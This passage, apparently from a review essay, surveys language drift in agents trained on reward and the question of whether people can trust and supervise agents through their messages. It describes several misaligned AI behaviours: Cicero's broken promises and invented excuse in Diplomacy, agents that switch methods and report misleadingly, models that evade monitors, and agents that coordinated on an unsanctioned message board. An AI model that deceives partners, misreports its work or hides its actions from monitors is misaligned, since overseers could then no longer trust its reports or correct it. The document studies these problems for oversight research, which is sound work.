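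In the translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score roughly unchanged. These agents learned from gradients passed back through the messages, much as in DIAL, but the training still rewarded only the German. Supervised self-play is a simpler alternative that keeps training on human translations during the game. With a heavy weight on the human examples, it scored 1.2 points higher than seeded iterated learning in English but 3.6 points lower in German.

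The copying does not remove the pressure to drift. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English soon got much worse while the German kept improving. The method also protected grammar better than meaning. Messages became more probable as English under the language model, but they did not identify the right picture any better, and rare words remained a problem.

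Lu, Singhal and colleagues found further weaknesses in both methods in their follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020). Agents trained with supervised self-play kept their English for about 150,000 steps before it collapsed. Giving the human examples more weight only delayed the collapse, so its apparent success in the first study may have depended on when training ended. At the time of the collapse, the changes that would have improved task performance began to point in the opposite direction from those that would have improved the English. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but the agent gave a lower probability to human-written sentences. Adding human examples to the teachers' training in seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse and gave the best English scores, though supervised self-play still modelled human sentences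 better.

### More tasks for the same words

People use the same words for many purposes, so changing a word's meaning to suit one purpose can make it less useful for the others. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) applies this idea to a planner and its controller.

They first analysed a game with two instructions, "push red" and "push blue". The planner sees a shape that determines the right button. Let $p$ be the probability that it sends the instruction naming that button, and $c$ the probability that the controller obeys the instruction's ordinary meaning. Training on reward changes them at these rates:

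$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the controller has learned some English, with $c = 0.7$, but the planner mostly sends the wrong instruction, with $p = 0.2$. Then $p$ rises at a rate of 0.2 while $c$ falls at 0.3. The controller unlearns the meaning of "red" faster than the planner learns to use it, and they end up with the two meanings swapped. This happens whenever $p + c$ starts below 1.

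Suppose a second task, with its own planner but the same controller, swaps the correct button for each shape. If the two planners start out identical, the second task pushes $c$ up at a rate of 0.3, which exactly cancels the push from the first. The controller's interpretation of "red" holds steady while the planners learn to use the word, and from then on both tasks reinforce its ordinary meaning. Jacob and colleagues prove that drift can't occur in this game if $c$ starts above one half. The proof assumes two opposite tasks, planners that start out identical, and agents that can each be described by a single number, so it explains how the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will work in real systems.

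They then tried the method in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a planner picks from 500 common human instructions and a controller commands an army. Because the planner can only pick from this list, the grammar can't drift. Both agents first learned by imitating people, then from winning and losing. One controller trained on the ordinary game, and another trained on that game plus two variants with different rules for which units beat which.

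The single-task controller won 48.4% of games and the multitask one 60.7% when paired with a planner that only imitated people, but the multitask controller had played three times as many games in total. A single-task controller that had played three times as many games won 59.2%, which reduced the multitask controller's lead from 12.3 points to 1.5. In three comparisons with planners from other variants of the game, the multitask controller was still ahead by 2 to 4 points after the same adjustment.

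Better evidence comes from what the controllers built when an instruction named a unit. Jacob and colleagues added up the probabilities of building the wrong unit across all unit types and got 2.98 for the single-task controller and 1.98 for the multitask one. The meaning of "swordman" changed the most. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so a controller that built a spearman in response to "swordman" tended to win more often, and reward reinforced the mistake.

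### Does more reward require more drift?

Most of these experiments used small networks built for one game. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study drift in the written reasoning of modern language models. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, rewards a model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. The model writes its reasoning before the answer, but the form of that reasoning doesn't affect the reward. They argue that drift can't be limited without limiting reward, so the most capable models would be harder for people to monitor.

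They define drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a question $x$, let $P(z, y \mid x)$ be the probability that human language gives to reasoning $z$ followed by answer $y$, and let $\pi(z, y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for the same text. The drift is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z, y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z, y \mid x)}{\pi(z, y \mid x)}\right]$$

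where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. It becomes large if people sometimes write things that the model almost never writes.

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that training on reward sets no upper limit on drift. Their proof uses a hypothetical model that writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, but makes the drift grow without bound.

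According to the second theorem, supervised training does limit drift. It raises the probability of example texts, so a model that gave them almost no probability would do badly at its training objective. The limit depends on the examples and the starting model, and it may be high. The two theorems compare the largest possible drift under each kind of training, so a particular supervised run could still drift more than a particular reward run, as Sullivan and Koller point out.

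The third theorem is that a higher limit on drift always allows a higher maximum reward. The model with the highest possible reward would give all its probability to the most likely answer. People sometimes give other answers, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within a given limit raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed that limit.

The proof is valid, but it works because the measure includes the answer. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and wrongly 10% of the time, and the model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.001. If its reasoning matches the human distribution and tells us nothing about the answer, the drift is

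$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.999} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 0.37$$

If the probability of a wrong answer falls to 0.000001, the drift nearly triples, to about 1.06. The expected reward rises by less than 0.001, and the reasoning is exactly as readable as before.

The divergence always splits into a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer given the reasoning. A model could get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward by changing only its answers, which would keep the first part at zero. The third theorem would therefore be false if drift referred only to changes in the reasoning.

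Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they still count this as drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, they argue, a model with human-like reasoning and correct answers would often write a wrong argument followed by the right answer, so its words could no longer mean what they seem to. This is a fair objection to that particular model. But a model could instead write the good arguments that people produce only rarely. If 1% of human solutions are correct and the model writes solutions of that kind 99% of the time, the drift is

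$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.5$$

even if every one of its solutions is clear English that a good mathematician might have written. The measure can't tell a model that has become unreadable from one that has become better than most people.

The evidence is mixed on whether keeping language readable lowers reward in practice. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese; a penalty on mixing made its text more readable but lowered its performance. In the translation game, though, keeping the messages close to English improved the German translations. Sullivan and Koller have not tested the third theorem experimentally but plan to.

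### What happened to three small models

The experiments compared two ways of training Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with written solutions. Each model had five training runs on reward and five on imitating the solutions.

To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut each example off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Other small language models then read the fragment, without the question, and guessed the answer the first model went on to give. The legibility figures below are the area between the curves for the two kinds of training, and a negative number means the reward-trained reasoning was harder to follow.

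| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct answers after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The outside readers' results hardly changed (−0.28, −0.18 and 0.01) when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. They think drift comes from having to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it often then invented another question and answered that too. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. This explanation fits the results, but only one model had less to learn and two had more, so other differences between the models could also be responsible.

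The test also measures how early the reasoning reveals the answer. Reward-trained Llama often began by restating facts from the question, such as the number of customers on Tuesday, in stiff but clear sentences. A reader who sees only the first half of such a text has less information about the answer, however readable the text is. The comparison is also with supervised runs rather than untrained models, and imitation may have made the supervised reasoning easier to follow than it was before training.

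The examples include some real changes of meaning. One Llama run called the price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog" but still got the right answer. Another wrote "2 − 25 = 23" to mean two fewer than 25. A person can work out both, and Sullivan and Koller say the drift in these small models is much milder than the unreadable reasoning seen in some leading ones.

The last row of the table is about whether separate runs drift in the same direction. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma runs were worse at interpreting each other's reasoning than supervised runs were, which suggests that each had developed its own habits, as separately trained scouts and hunters do. But reasoning that reveals the answer late would be harder for any reader to follow, so the result is weaker evidence of separate habits than it seems.

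### Frozen and co-trained listeners

These results concern a model's private reasoning and don't directly cover messages between agents, but the first theorem should also apply to a speaker and a listener that train together. Such a pair is the closest equivalent because a model that reasons in writing is both speaker and listener, and training changes both roles at once. The pair's reward depends only on what the listener does, so it doesn't discourage the speaker from sending strange messages if the listener can learn to read them.

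If the listener is frozen, the speaker earns the task reward by using words as the listener already understands them. In the four-room game, suppose the hunter understands English and can't learn anything else. A scout that uses the English names earns 1, one that swaps "kitchen" and "cellar" earns 1/2, and one that gets every name wrong earns 0. If the hunter is trained along with the scout, any of the 24 one-to-one codes can earn 1.

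Lazaridou and colleagues tested this by retraining four of their speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. The speaker that learned captions first, and was then penalised for departing from them, improved from 69% to 75% success with people. A simpler reranker improved from 81% to 86%, and the best reranker barely changed, from 86% to 87%. The speaker that learned from captions and reward together fell from 71% to 68%. If each figure again comes from about 400 judgements, the two larger gains are each a little under two standard errors.

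The speaker can learn to exploit a frozen listener's quirks. The speaker that fell to 68% with people succeeded 80% of the time with the frozen listener, presumably because some of its messages worked on that network but not on a person. Similarly, the Facebook negotiator easily beat its frozen partner but did worse with people.

Freezing the listener also preserves its mistakes. In MiniRTS, the planner and controller that imitated people won 30.3% of games, and training them together on reward raised this to 65.7%. Some of that gain must have come from the controller playing better than the people it had copied, which a frozen controller could not have done. As a compromise, the Among Us study froze one crewmate while the others learned.

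Designers should test a speaker with a different listener from the one it trained with. Across the speakers in Lazaridou and colleagues' study, success with co-trained listeners did not predict success with people, but success with a listener that took no part in training did. Once a speaker has trained with that listener too, their score together is no longer a fair test, and the designer needs to test the speaker with another listener or with people.

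## Can people trust and supervise agents through their messages?

A speaker can write perfect English, make sense to unfamiliar listeners, and still gain by misleading them. The scout in the four-room game has no reason to mislead the hunter, because it gets a reward of 1 only if the hunter finds the target. If a designer also gave the scout a large reward whenever the hunter opened the kitchen door, it would have a reason to send "The target is in the kitchen" whatever it saw.

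### How much a biased speaker can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a sender conveys to a receiver when the two want different things. In their model, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message that has no direct effect on either one's payoff. The receiver then picks an action that affects them both.

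Suppose a scout inspects a damaged wall and a builder decides how much material to bring. The damage $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the builder brings $y$, its loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, so it wants to bring exactly $\theta$. The scout's loss is $(y-\theta-b)^2$, so it wants the builder to bring $\theta+b$.

With $b = 1/20$, exact reports can't stay reliable, because if the builder believed them, the scout would report damage of 0.50 as 0.55. A builder that noticed would subtract 0.05, the scout would add more, and the reports would become uninformative. A coarse report such as "light" or "heavy" can remain reliable, because the scout can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may bring more material than even the scout wants.

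Say the categories are intervals with cuts at $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, and the builder brings the midpoint of whichever interval it hears. At a cut, the scout must be indifferent between the two neighbouring categories, so its preferred amount lies halfway between their midpoints:

$$a_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i}{2} + \frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

This rearranges to

$$a_{i+1} - a_i = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b$$

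so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. If there are $N$ intervals and the first has length $d$, the lengths add up to $Nd + 2bN(N-1) = 1$. Since $d$ must be positive, $2bN(N-1)$ must be less than 1.

With $b = 1/20$, that quantity is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the scout can convey at most three. Their lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. When the damage is exactly 2/15, the scout would like the builder to bring 11/60. The builder brings 4/60 after hearing "light" and 18/60 after hearing "moderate", and both amounts are 7/60 away from what the scout would like.

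With $b = 1/4$, two intervals would leave the first with no length, so the scout conveys nothing. Even with $b = 1/100$, the scout can use at most seven intervals. Lecture slides from Columbia University state a theorem that any smaller number is also possible, including a single interval, where the builder learns nothing from the scout.

The builder's average loss is 0.083 with no message, 0.016 with three categories and 0 with exact reports. The scout's is always 0.0025 higher. The scout would also gain if it could commit to telling the exact truth, since its loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025. A designer who cares only about an agent's own score therefore has a reason to build one that can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, contrasts games like this one, where messages don't directly affect payoffs, with games in which a sender can withhold information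 but cannot state anything false.

Nobody in Crawford and Sobel's model is fooled. The builder knows the scout's bias and interprets "heavy" accordingly, so their conflict of interest makes messages vague rather than deceptive. Deception requires the listener to be mistaken about what the speaker wants, as a person dealing with an unfamiliar agent may well be.

### Rewards that only look shared

If $b = 0$, the intervals can be arbitrarily narrow. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model likewise notes that people whose interests are completely aligned can communicate freely. A shared reward therefore removes the motive to mislead a teammate, although the message may still be mistaken, ignored or in a private code.

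A small private bonus is enough to restore the motive. Suppose the scout and the builder share the loss $(y-\theta)^2$, and the designer also gives the scout 0.1 for each unit of material delivered, perhaps to encourage it to find work. The scout now wants to minimise $(y-\theta)^2 - 0.1y$, which is smallest at $y = \theta + 1/20$, the case with three categories. The speaking reward in the Among Us study is another example, because it rewarded crewmates for changing beliefs whether or not their evidence was real.

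Even agents that share a reward may have a reason to mislead their human supervisor. If the reward leaves out something the supervisor cares about, and the supervisor can stop the task, a reassuring report earns the team more reward than an accurate one.

### Cicero and its plans

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players with partly shared and partly opposed interests compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their moves simultaneously, and no agreement is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, which Meta built to play the game by negotiating in ordinary English.

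Cicero's planner predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, then picks a response. It relies on estimates of future success learned through reinforcement learning, in games against itself with a penalty for straying from human play. The planner then passes an "intent" to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The intent consists of the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it seeks from its partner. The language model had learned to write text that fits a given intent from 12.9 million messages in human games. Cicero was protected from language drift because reward was used to train its planning but not its wording.

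Bakhtin and colleagues had experts judge messages for 126 situations before any filtering. The experts found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 83% from a model that saw the board but had no intent. Several filters then removed bad messages:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test.
- Another filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent. It caught 65% of them, and rejected 24% of all messages in the process.
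- A third dropped messages likely to lower Cicero's expected result, for example by telling a neighbour about a coming attack. Experts preferred the messages it kept to those it dropped 62% of the time.

If those rates held in live play, about 7% of drafts would contradict the plan and a third of those would get past the second filter. That is around 2.5% of messages, or three per game at the rate Cicero wrote them.

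Meta entered Cicero in 40 online Diplomacy games against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. The opponents didn't know they were facing a machine until the team told them afterwards. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, write that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and feared that players would treat a known machine differently. In earlier games without conversation, some people had tried to identify the agent to attack it.

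### Was it honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They conditioned its messages on the moves it planned. To train the model that labels human messages with intents, they used only situations where the speaker seemed truthful. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, told Vice in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. He said it learned not to volunteer information, but would usually answer a direct question honestly.

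Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and, in *AI Deception*, called Cicero "an expert liar". In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. It also broke earlier agreements, including one with England to keep a zone free of troops. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

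Mike Lewis, who had also worked on the Facebook negotiators, explained the broken promises differently. According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, he said that Cicero's messages match its plan when it sends them, but that the plan sometimes changes later. The essay concedes that this could technically be true of every message in the North Sea episode, since Cicero recalculates its plan each time it sends or receives one. The essay still rejects the defence as absurd, because the effect on England was the same as if Cicero had lied.

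The formula for Cicero's final moves supports part of each account. It picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is how well Cicero expects to do, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person who had held the same conversations would make that move, and $\lambda = 0.003$. Suppose people who had made a certain promise would keep it with probability 0.9, and would break it with a particular attack with probability 0.1. The second term favours keeping the promise by only $0.003 \times \ln 9 \approx 0.007$. If $u$ is a share of the final score, Cicero attacks whenever it expects to gain more than 0.7 of a percentage point. So the system tied messages to the current plan fairly tightly, and tied later moves to past messages very loosely.

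The honesty measures also covered only part of what Cicero wrote. Cicero's half of the intent was its real plan, but the partner's half was whichever plausible move would help Cicero most. The story about the girlfriend involved no moves, so it could not contradict Cicero's plan.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, whether or not it is intentional. By that definition, Cicero could be deceptive even if its messages were accurate when sent, provided it regularly changed its plans afterwards. But a few striking examples don't show how often this happened, or whether Cicero was more deceptive than the people it played.

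### What happened when people knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 new games in which people knew that some of their opponents were machines. Cicero won 20 of them. People wrote down their intended moves before negotiating, and the researchers used a program to extract promises and suggestions from the messages. They counted a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the final orders, and counted persuasion as successful if the receiver made a suggested move that had not been in its original plan.

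| Sender and receiver | Broken commitments, per message | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages the receiver thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| A person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% | not applicable |
| A person to a person | 1.5% | 21.1% | 7.1% |

People thought Cicero lied twice as often as human players did, yet it broke fewer commitments per message. Cicero wrote almost twice as many messages as a human player, so the difference per game was smaller, with Cicero breaking about 1.3 commitments and each person about 1.4. Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real. The program also couldn't detect a betrayed alliance unless someone had named a specific move, so it would miss some of the behaviour that Park and colleagues describe.

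To test how much Cicero's success depended on talking, Wongkamjan and colleagues also had seven copies play each other in 180 games, with only three of the copies able to send messages. Replacing those messages with random ones from old games made little difference. The best form of communication added 0.2 territories (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. This test doesn't show how much talking helped against people, but the result is consistent with the low persuasion rate. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero can identify good moves but "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

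"Expert liar" therefore seems too strong, and "largely honest" is true only in the narrow sense that Cicero's messages usually matched its plan when it sent them. An ally deciding whether to leave a border undefended needs to know what Cicero will do after the conversation ends. Cicero's design gave allies little assurance about that, and they didn't know about its honesty measures, so they couldn't have relied on them.

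The people in the study were poor judges of honesty. Senders labelled 45 of their messages to each other as lies, and the receivers spotted five of them.

### Reading the messages without seeing the actions

Diplomacy players see every move once the turn ends, but a manager reading a log of messages may not see every action. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulated a trading firm in which one language model played every role. A founder set the level of competitive pressure, and a manager wrote reviews of two traders and divided 2.0 units of capital between them.

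When the founder attached consequences to poor performance, the average gap between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85. Explicit threats to remove capital appeared in only 0.3% of the manager's messages, and in fewer than 1% at every level of pressure, so someone watching for threats would have missed the change.

When a review was clearly positive or negative and the trader's capital also changed, the change usually matched the review. But 66 of the 195 clearly positive reviews in that group came with a cut in capital. Zhang and colleagues describe the risk as understatement rather than deception, and recommend monitoring allocations alongside messages.

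That advice is sensible, but the experiment is a limited test of it. The researchers searched for a fixed list of phrases and know of three threats of dismissal that the list missed. They didn't ask whether a careful reader could have worked out the allocations. The increase in the gap also depends heavily on one level of pressure. Without that level, the increase falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and is no longer significant in one of their two statistical tests.

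Final reports can leave things out too. *MCAIR* (2026) describes agents that fail to finish a task by the required method, then use another without mentioning the switch. A robot sent to read a pressure gauge might find its view blocked, copy yesterday's reading and report "pressure normal". The report is readable and may be correct, but the supervisor would wrongly believe the robot had checked the gauge.

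### Does the explanation match the cause?

Research on language models' written reasoning has developed ways to test this. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the computation behind the answer. Researchers can't observe that computation directly, so they test whether reading the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can tell from it that something, such as a planted hint, changed the answer.

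The same tests make sense for messages. Suppose a scout writes "Go to the cellar, because I saw the target there." If that is the real reason, the scout should stop sending the hunter to the cellar when the target is moved out of sight. If it keeps doing so because the target was usually in the cellar during training, the explanation is unfaithful, although the advice may often be right.

The monitorability score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it clears. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

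Faithfulness and monitorability don't guarantee each other. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites evidence that reasoning can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of failed monitoring, in which three language models judged analyses of possible security flaws in code. Although the judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, they put DeepSeek-14B's analyses in the right category only 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

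In Li and colleagues' other case, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that reading the reasoning helped.

These results apply only partly to messages. A model often has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, so the text is at least involved in producing the answer. A message to a teammate may play no part in the sender's own decision. In Lowe and colleagues' payoff game, messages predicted the sender's action because the same network produced both, and Cicero forms its plan before it writes the sentence describing it. The receiver, however, takes the message as an input, and researchers can test its effect by replacing it. A message log is therefore likely to be better evidence of why the receiver acted than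 of why the sender did, provided the receiver was actually using the messages.

### Can a supervisor count on readable reasoning?

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring written reasoning. The model must need to write its reasoning down, the text must be readable, it must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must reveal more than watching actions alone. Message logs can also fail each condition. The last is the easiest to overlook, because a monitor that sees both messages and actions may succeed only because of the actions.

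By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had between them reported on all five conditions, but no single company had covered them all. Monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the company's models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding is based largely on tests that instructed the models to try. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model to violate safety and security restrictions.

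*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that monitoring can lead agents to use hidden signals if the overseer's constraints conflict with the agents' objectives. However, OpenAI had seen no evidence of hidden messages in Astra's ordinary-looking reasoning.

### Instructions that leave out how

A supervisor can read a true message, see the agent follow it, and still get an unwanted result. For example, the message "Bring the eggs to the sink" doesn't include the requirement that the robot avoid a stool on the way. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* separates what an agent should do from how it should do it, and gives each its own reward. The high-level reward $r_H(o^-, s, o)$ scores the choice of subtask $o$ in state $s$ after the previous subtask $o^-$. The low-level reward $r_L(s, o, a)$ scores each action $a$ taken during that subtask.

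An ordinary reward $r(s, a)$ can't express some simple preferences. Suppose a person wants the robot to alternate between apples and eggs, and the sink holds one of each. If the state records only where things are, it doesn't show which item arrived last. An ordinary reward must then give "pick up an apple" the same score whether the last item was an apple or an egg, but the person wants an apple only after an egg. The high-level reward can score the two cases differently because it includes the previous subtask.

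In the experiments, GPT-4o received people's preferences as text and wrote the rewards as code. The table shows how many of the agents that completed their task also followed the preferences as well as possible.

| Reward used in training | Rescue simulation | Apples and eggs | Making a salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task reward plus an ordinary reward from GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
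| Task reward plus two-level rewards from GPT-4o | 69.2% | 62.5% | 92.9% |

The zeros in the first row matter most for supervision. Those agents completed the task, and a log of their subtasks would have shown nothing wrong with how they moved.

Two-level rewards have a large advantage, but part of it may come from clearer prompts. GPT-4o received separate high-level and low-level preferences when writing two-level rewards, but a single combined description when writing ordinary ones. In the salad task, an ordinary reward could have expressed the preferred chopping order, but GPT-4o rarely wrote one that did.

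Thirty people also rated videos of the agents from 1 to 5. They gave agents with two-level rewards an average of 4.47 for following the chopping order, and the other agents 1.70. In the rescue simulation, they rated both kinds of agent similarly for avoiding hazards, a goal that an ordinary reward could express fairly well.

All of this took place in simulation, with preferences that someone had written down before training. The method can't supply a preference that nobody mentioned. A planner that commands an already trained controller has another problem. It can add "and keep away from the stool" to its message, but the controller may never have learned to follow that part.

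### Who answers for the action?

Suppose a planner tells a robot to carry a box down to the cellar, and the robot drops it on someone. The planner may have wrongly reported that the stairs were clear. The robot may have misread a correct command, or followed it less carefully than everyone had assumed it would. The message may also have changed on the way. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies such faults, including silent ones in which only part of a message arrives. For example, "Carry the box down unless the stairs are wet" could reach the robot as "Carry the box down", and the robot might not notice that anything was missing because the shortened command is still a complete sentence.

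The agents can't pay compensation or change the design, so responsibility has to fall on the people and organisations that built, connected and deployed them. To divide it fairly, an investigator needs to know what each agent observed, sent and received. Rerunning the decision with a different message also helps. If the robot would have carried the box down anyway, the planner's message did not cause the accident, even if it was wrong.

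The receiver's own evidence also matters. In the missing-kettle episode, the humanoid had just failed to find the kettle, yet it confirmed the robot's false report. The fault lay partly with the robot and partly with a system that let a teammate's claim override what the humanoid had seen.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a person can struggle to work out what a whole system did even when every agent's actions are logged and legible. The 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran produced 27,665 messages, or about 1,150 per game. Reading one game's messages at five seconds each would take over an hour and a half, and comparing them with the moves would take longer. After agents at OpenAI coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent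 six days on the company's premises trying to understand what the agents had done.

It would therefore be unfair to hold a supervisor responsible for every harmful message just because it appeared on the screen in English. For high-stakes uses, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends outside validation and human oversight in addition to monitoring for known kinds of failure. In the cellar example, a designer could require the robot to look at the stairs before starting down, regardless of the planner's message. A designer who lets one unchecked message trigger an irreversible action should be held responsible for that choice, even if another agent wrote the message.

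## When is ordinary language a worse channel than numbers or code?

A robot that looks at the cellar stairs before starting down loses a second or two, which hardly matters when it is carrying a box. In faster tasks, even the time needed to write a message can matter. A language model writes one token after another, so at 100 tokens per second a 20-token message takes

$$\frac{20}{100} = 0.2 \text{ seconds}$$

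If a language model takes about 200 milliseconds to write a message, a controller that takes a step every 50 milliseconds will take four steps before the message is complete. CommNet computes its messages as part of the calculation that picks the action, so they are ready within a single step.

### Faster messages and fresher messages

At 20 tokens per second, a 20-token message takes one second to write, or 20 steps of 50 milliseconds each. A smaller model that writes 400 tokens per second finishes it in one step, but it must still be good enough for the job, and the smaller models tried in MARLIN were not. If a model that writes 100 tokens per second first produces 200 tokens of reasoning, the total delay is 2.2 seconds, or 44 steps. These figures exclude the time to read the prompt and send the message over a network.

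A planner can also write while the controller keeps acting on the previous instruction, but the message is out of date when it arrives. If the target moves at 1 metre per second, a report of its position is 20 centimetres off after 0.2 seconds. If the system started a new message at every step and had four in progress at once, the controller would receive one per step, but each would still describe the scene as it was four steps earlier.

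Writing messages also takes time in a team. If each message takes 0.2 seconds, five agents that take turns need a second to send one each. If they all write at once, they need only 0.2 seconds, but none of them can respond to what the others have written.

The time it takes to deliver a sentence matters more when the facts change quickly. "The ball is 30 centimetres to your left" may be false before the sentence ends, but the delay is less of a problem for a message like "the target is in the cellar", which may stay true for minutes.

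### Skipping the words

In latent communication, one language model passes some of its internal numbers to another instead of sending text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works on this, with a cut-off of 15 July 2026, and sorts most of them into three groups by what the sender passes on.

- An embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the model. A sender can pass a weighted mixture of embeddings, which shows how likely it thought each possible word was.
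- A hidden state is the vector for a token after one or more of the model's layers have processed it, so it also reflects the surrounding text.
- A key-value (KV) cache holds two vectors per layer for every token so far. The model compares each new token with the stored keys to decide which earlier tokens matter, then draws information from their values. Half of the eighteen works pass on caches.

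The receiver can place these vectors ahead of its own input, as if it had already processed the sender's text. It can also add them to its own hidden state, or use a trained component to blend the two.

Hidden states are appealing as messages because they have more capacity than text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, so 20 tokens convey at most about 330 bits. A single hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 32 bits each, takes up 131,072 bits. But most of those bits may be useless to the receiver. The hunter in the four-room game needs only two, and Liu warns that a larger message can do harm if it doesn't fit the way the receiver represents information internally.

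That fit is automatic only between copies of the same model. Different models may use vectors of different lengths, and even vectors of the same length can encode incompatible features. This is the same problem as with the 24 codes in the four-room game. Designers therefore train a translation step. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system that learns to map the sender's cache into the receiver's layers. Ten kinds of model would need $10 \times 9 = 90$ separate translators, one for each direction between each pair. With a shared intermediate format, they would need only 20, one into the format and one out of it for each model. English already works as a shared format for any model that can read it.

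Size is the other difficulty. By Liu's reckoning, a transfer saves time only if

$$\frac{S}{B} < T - c$$

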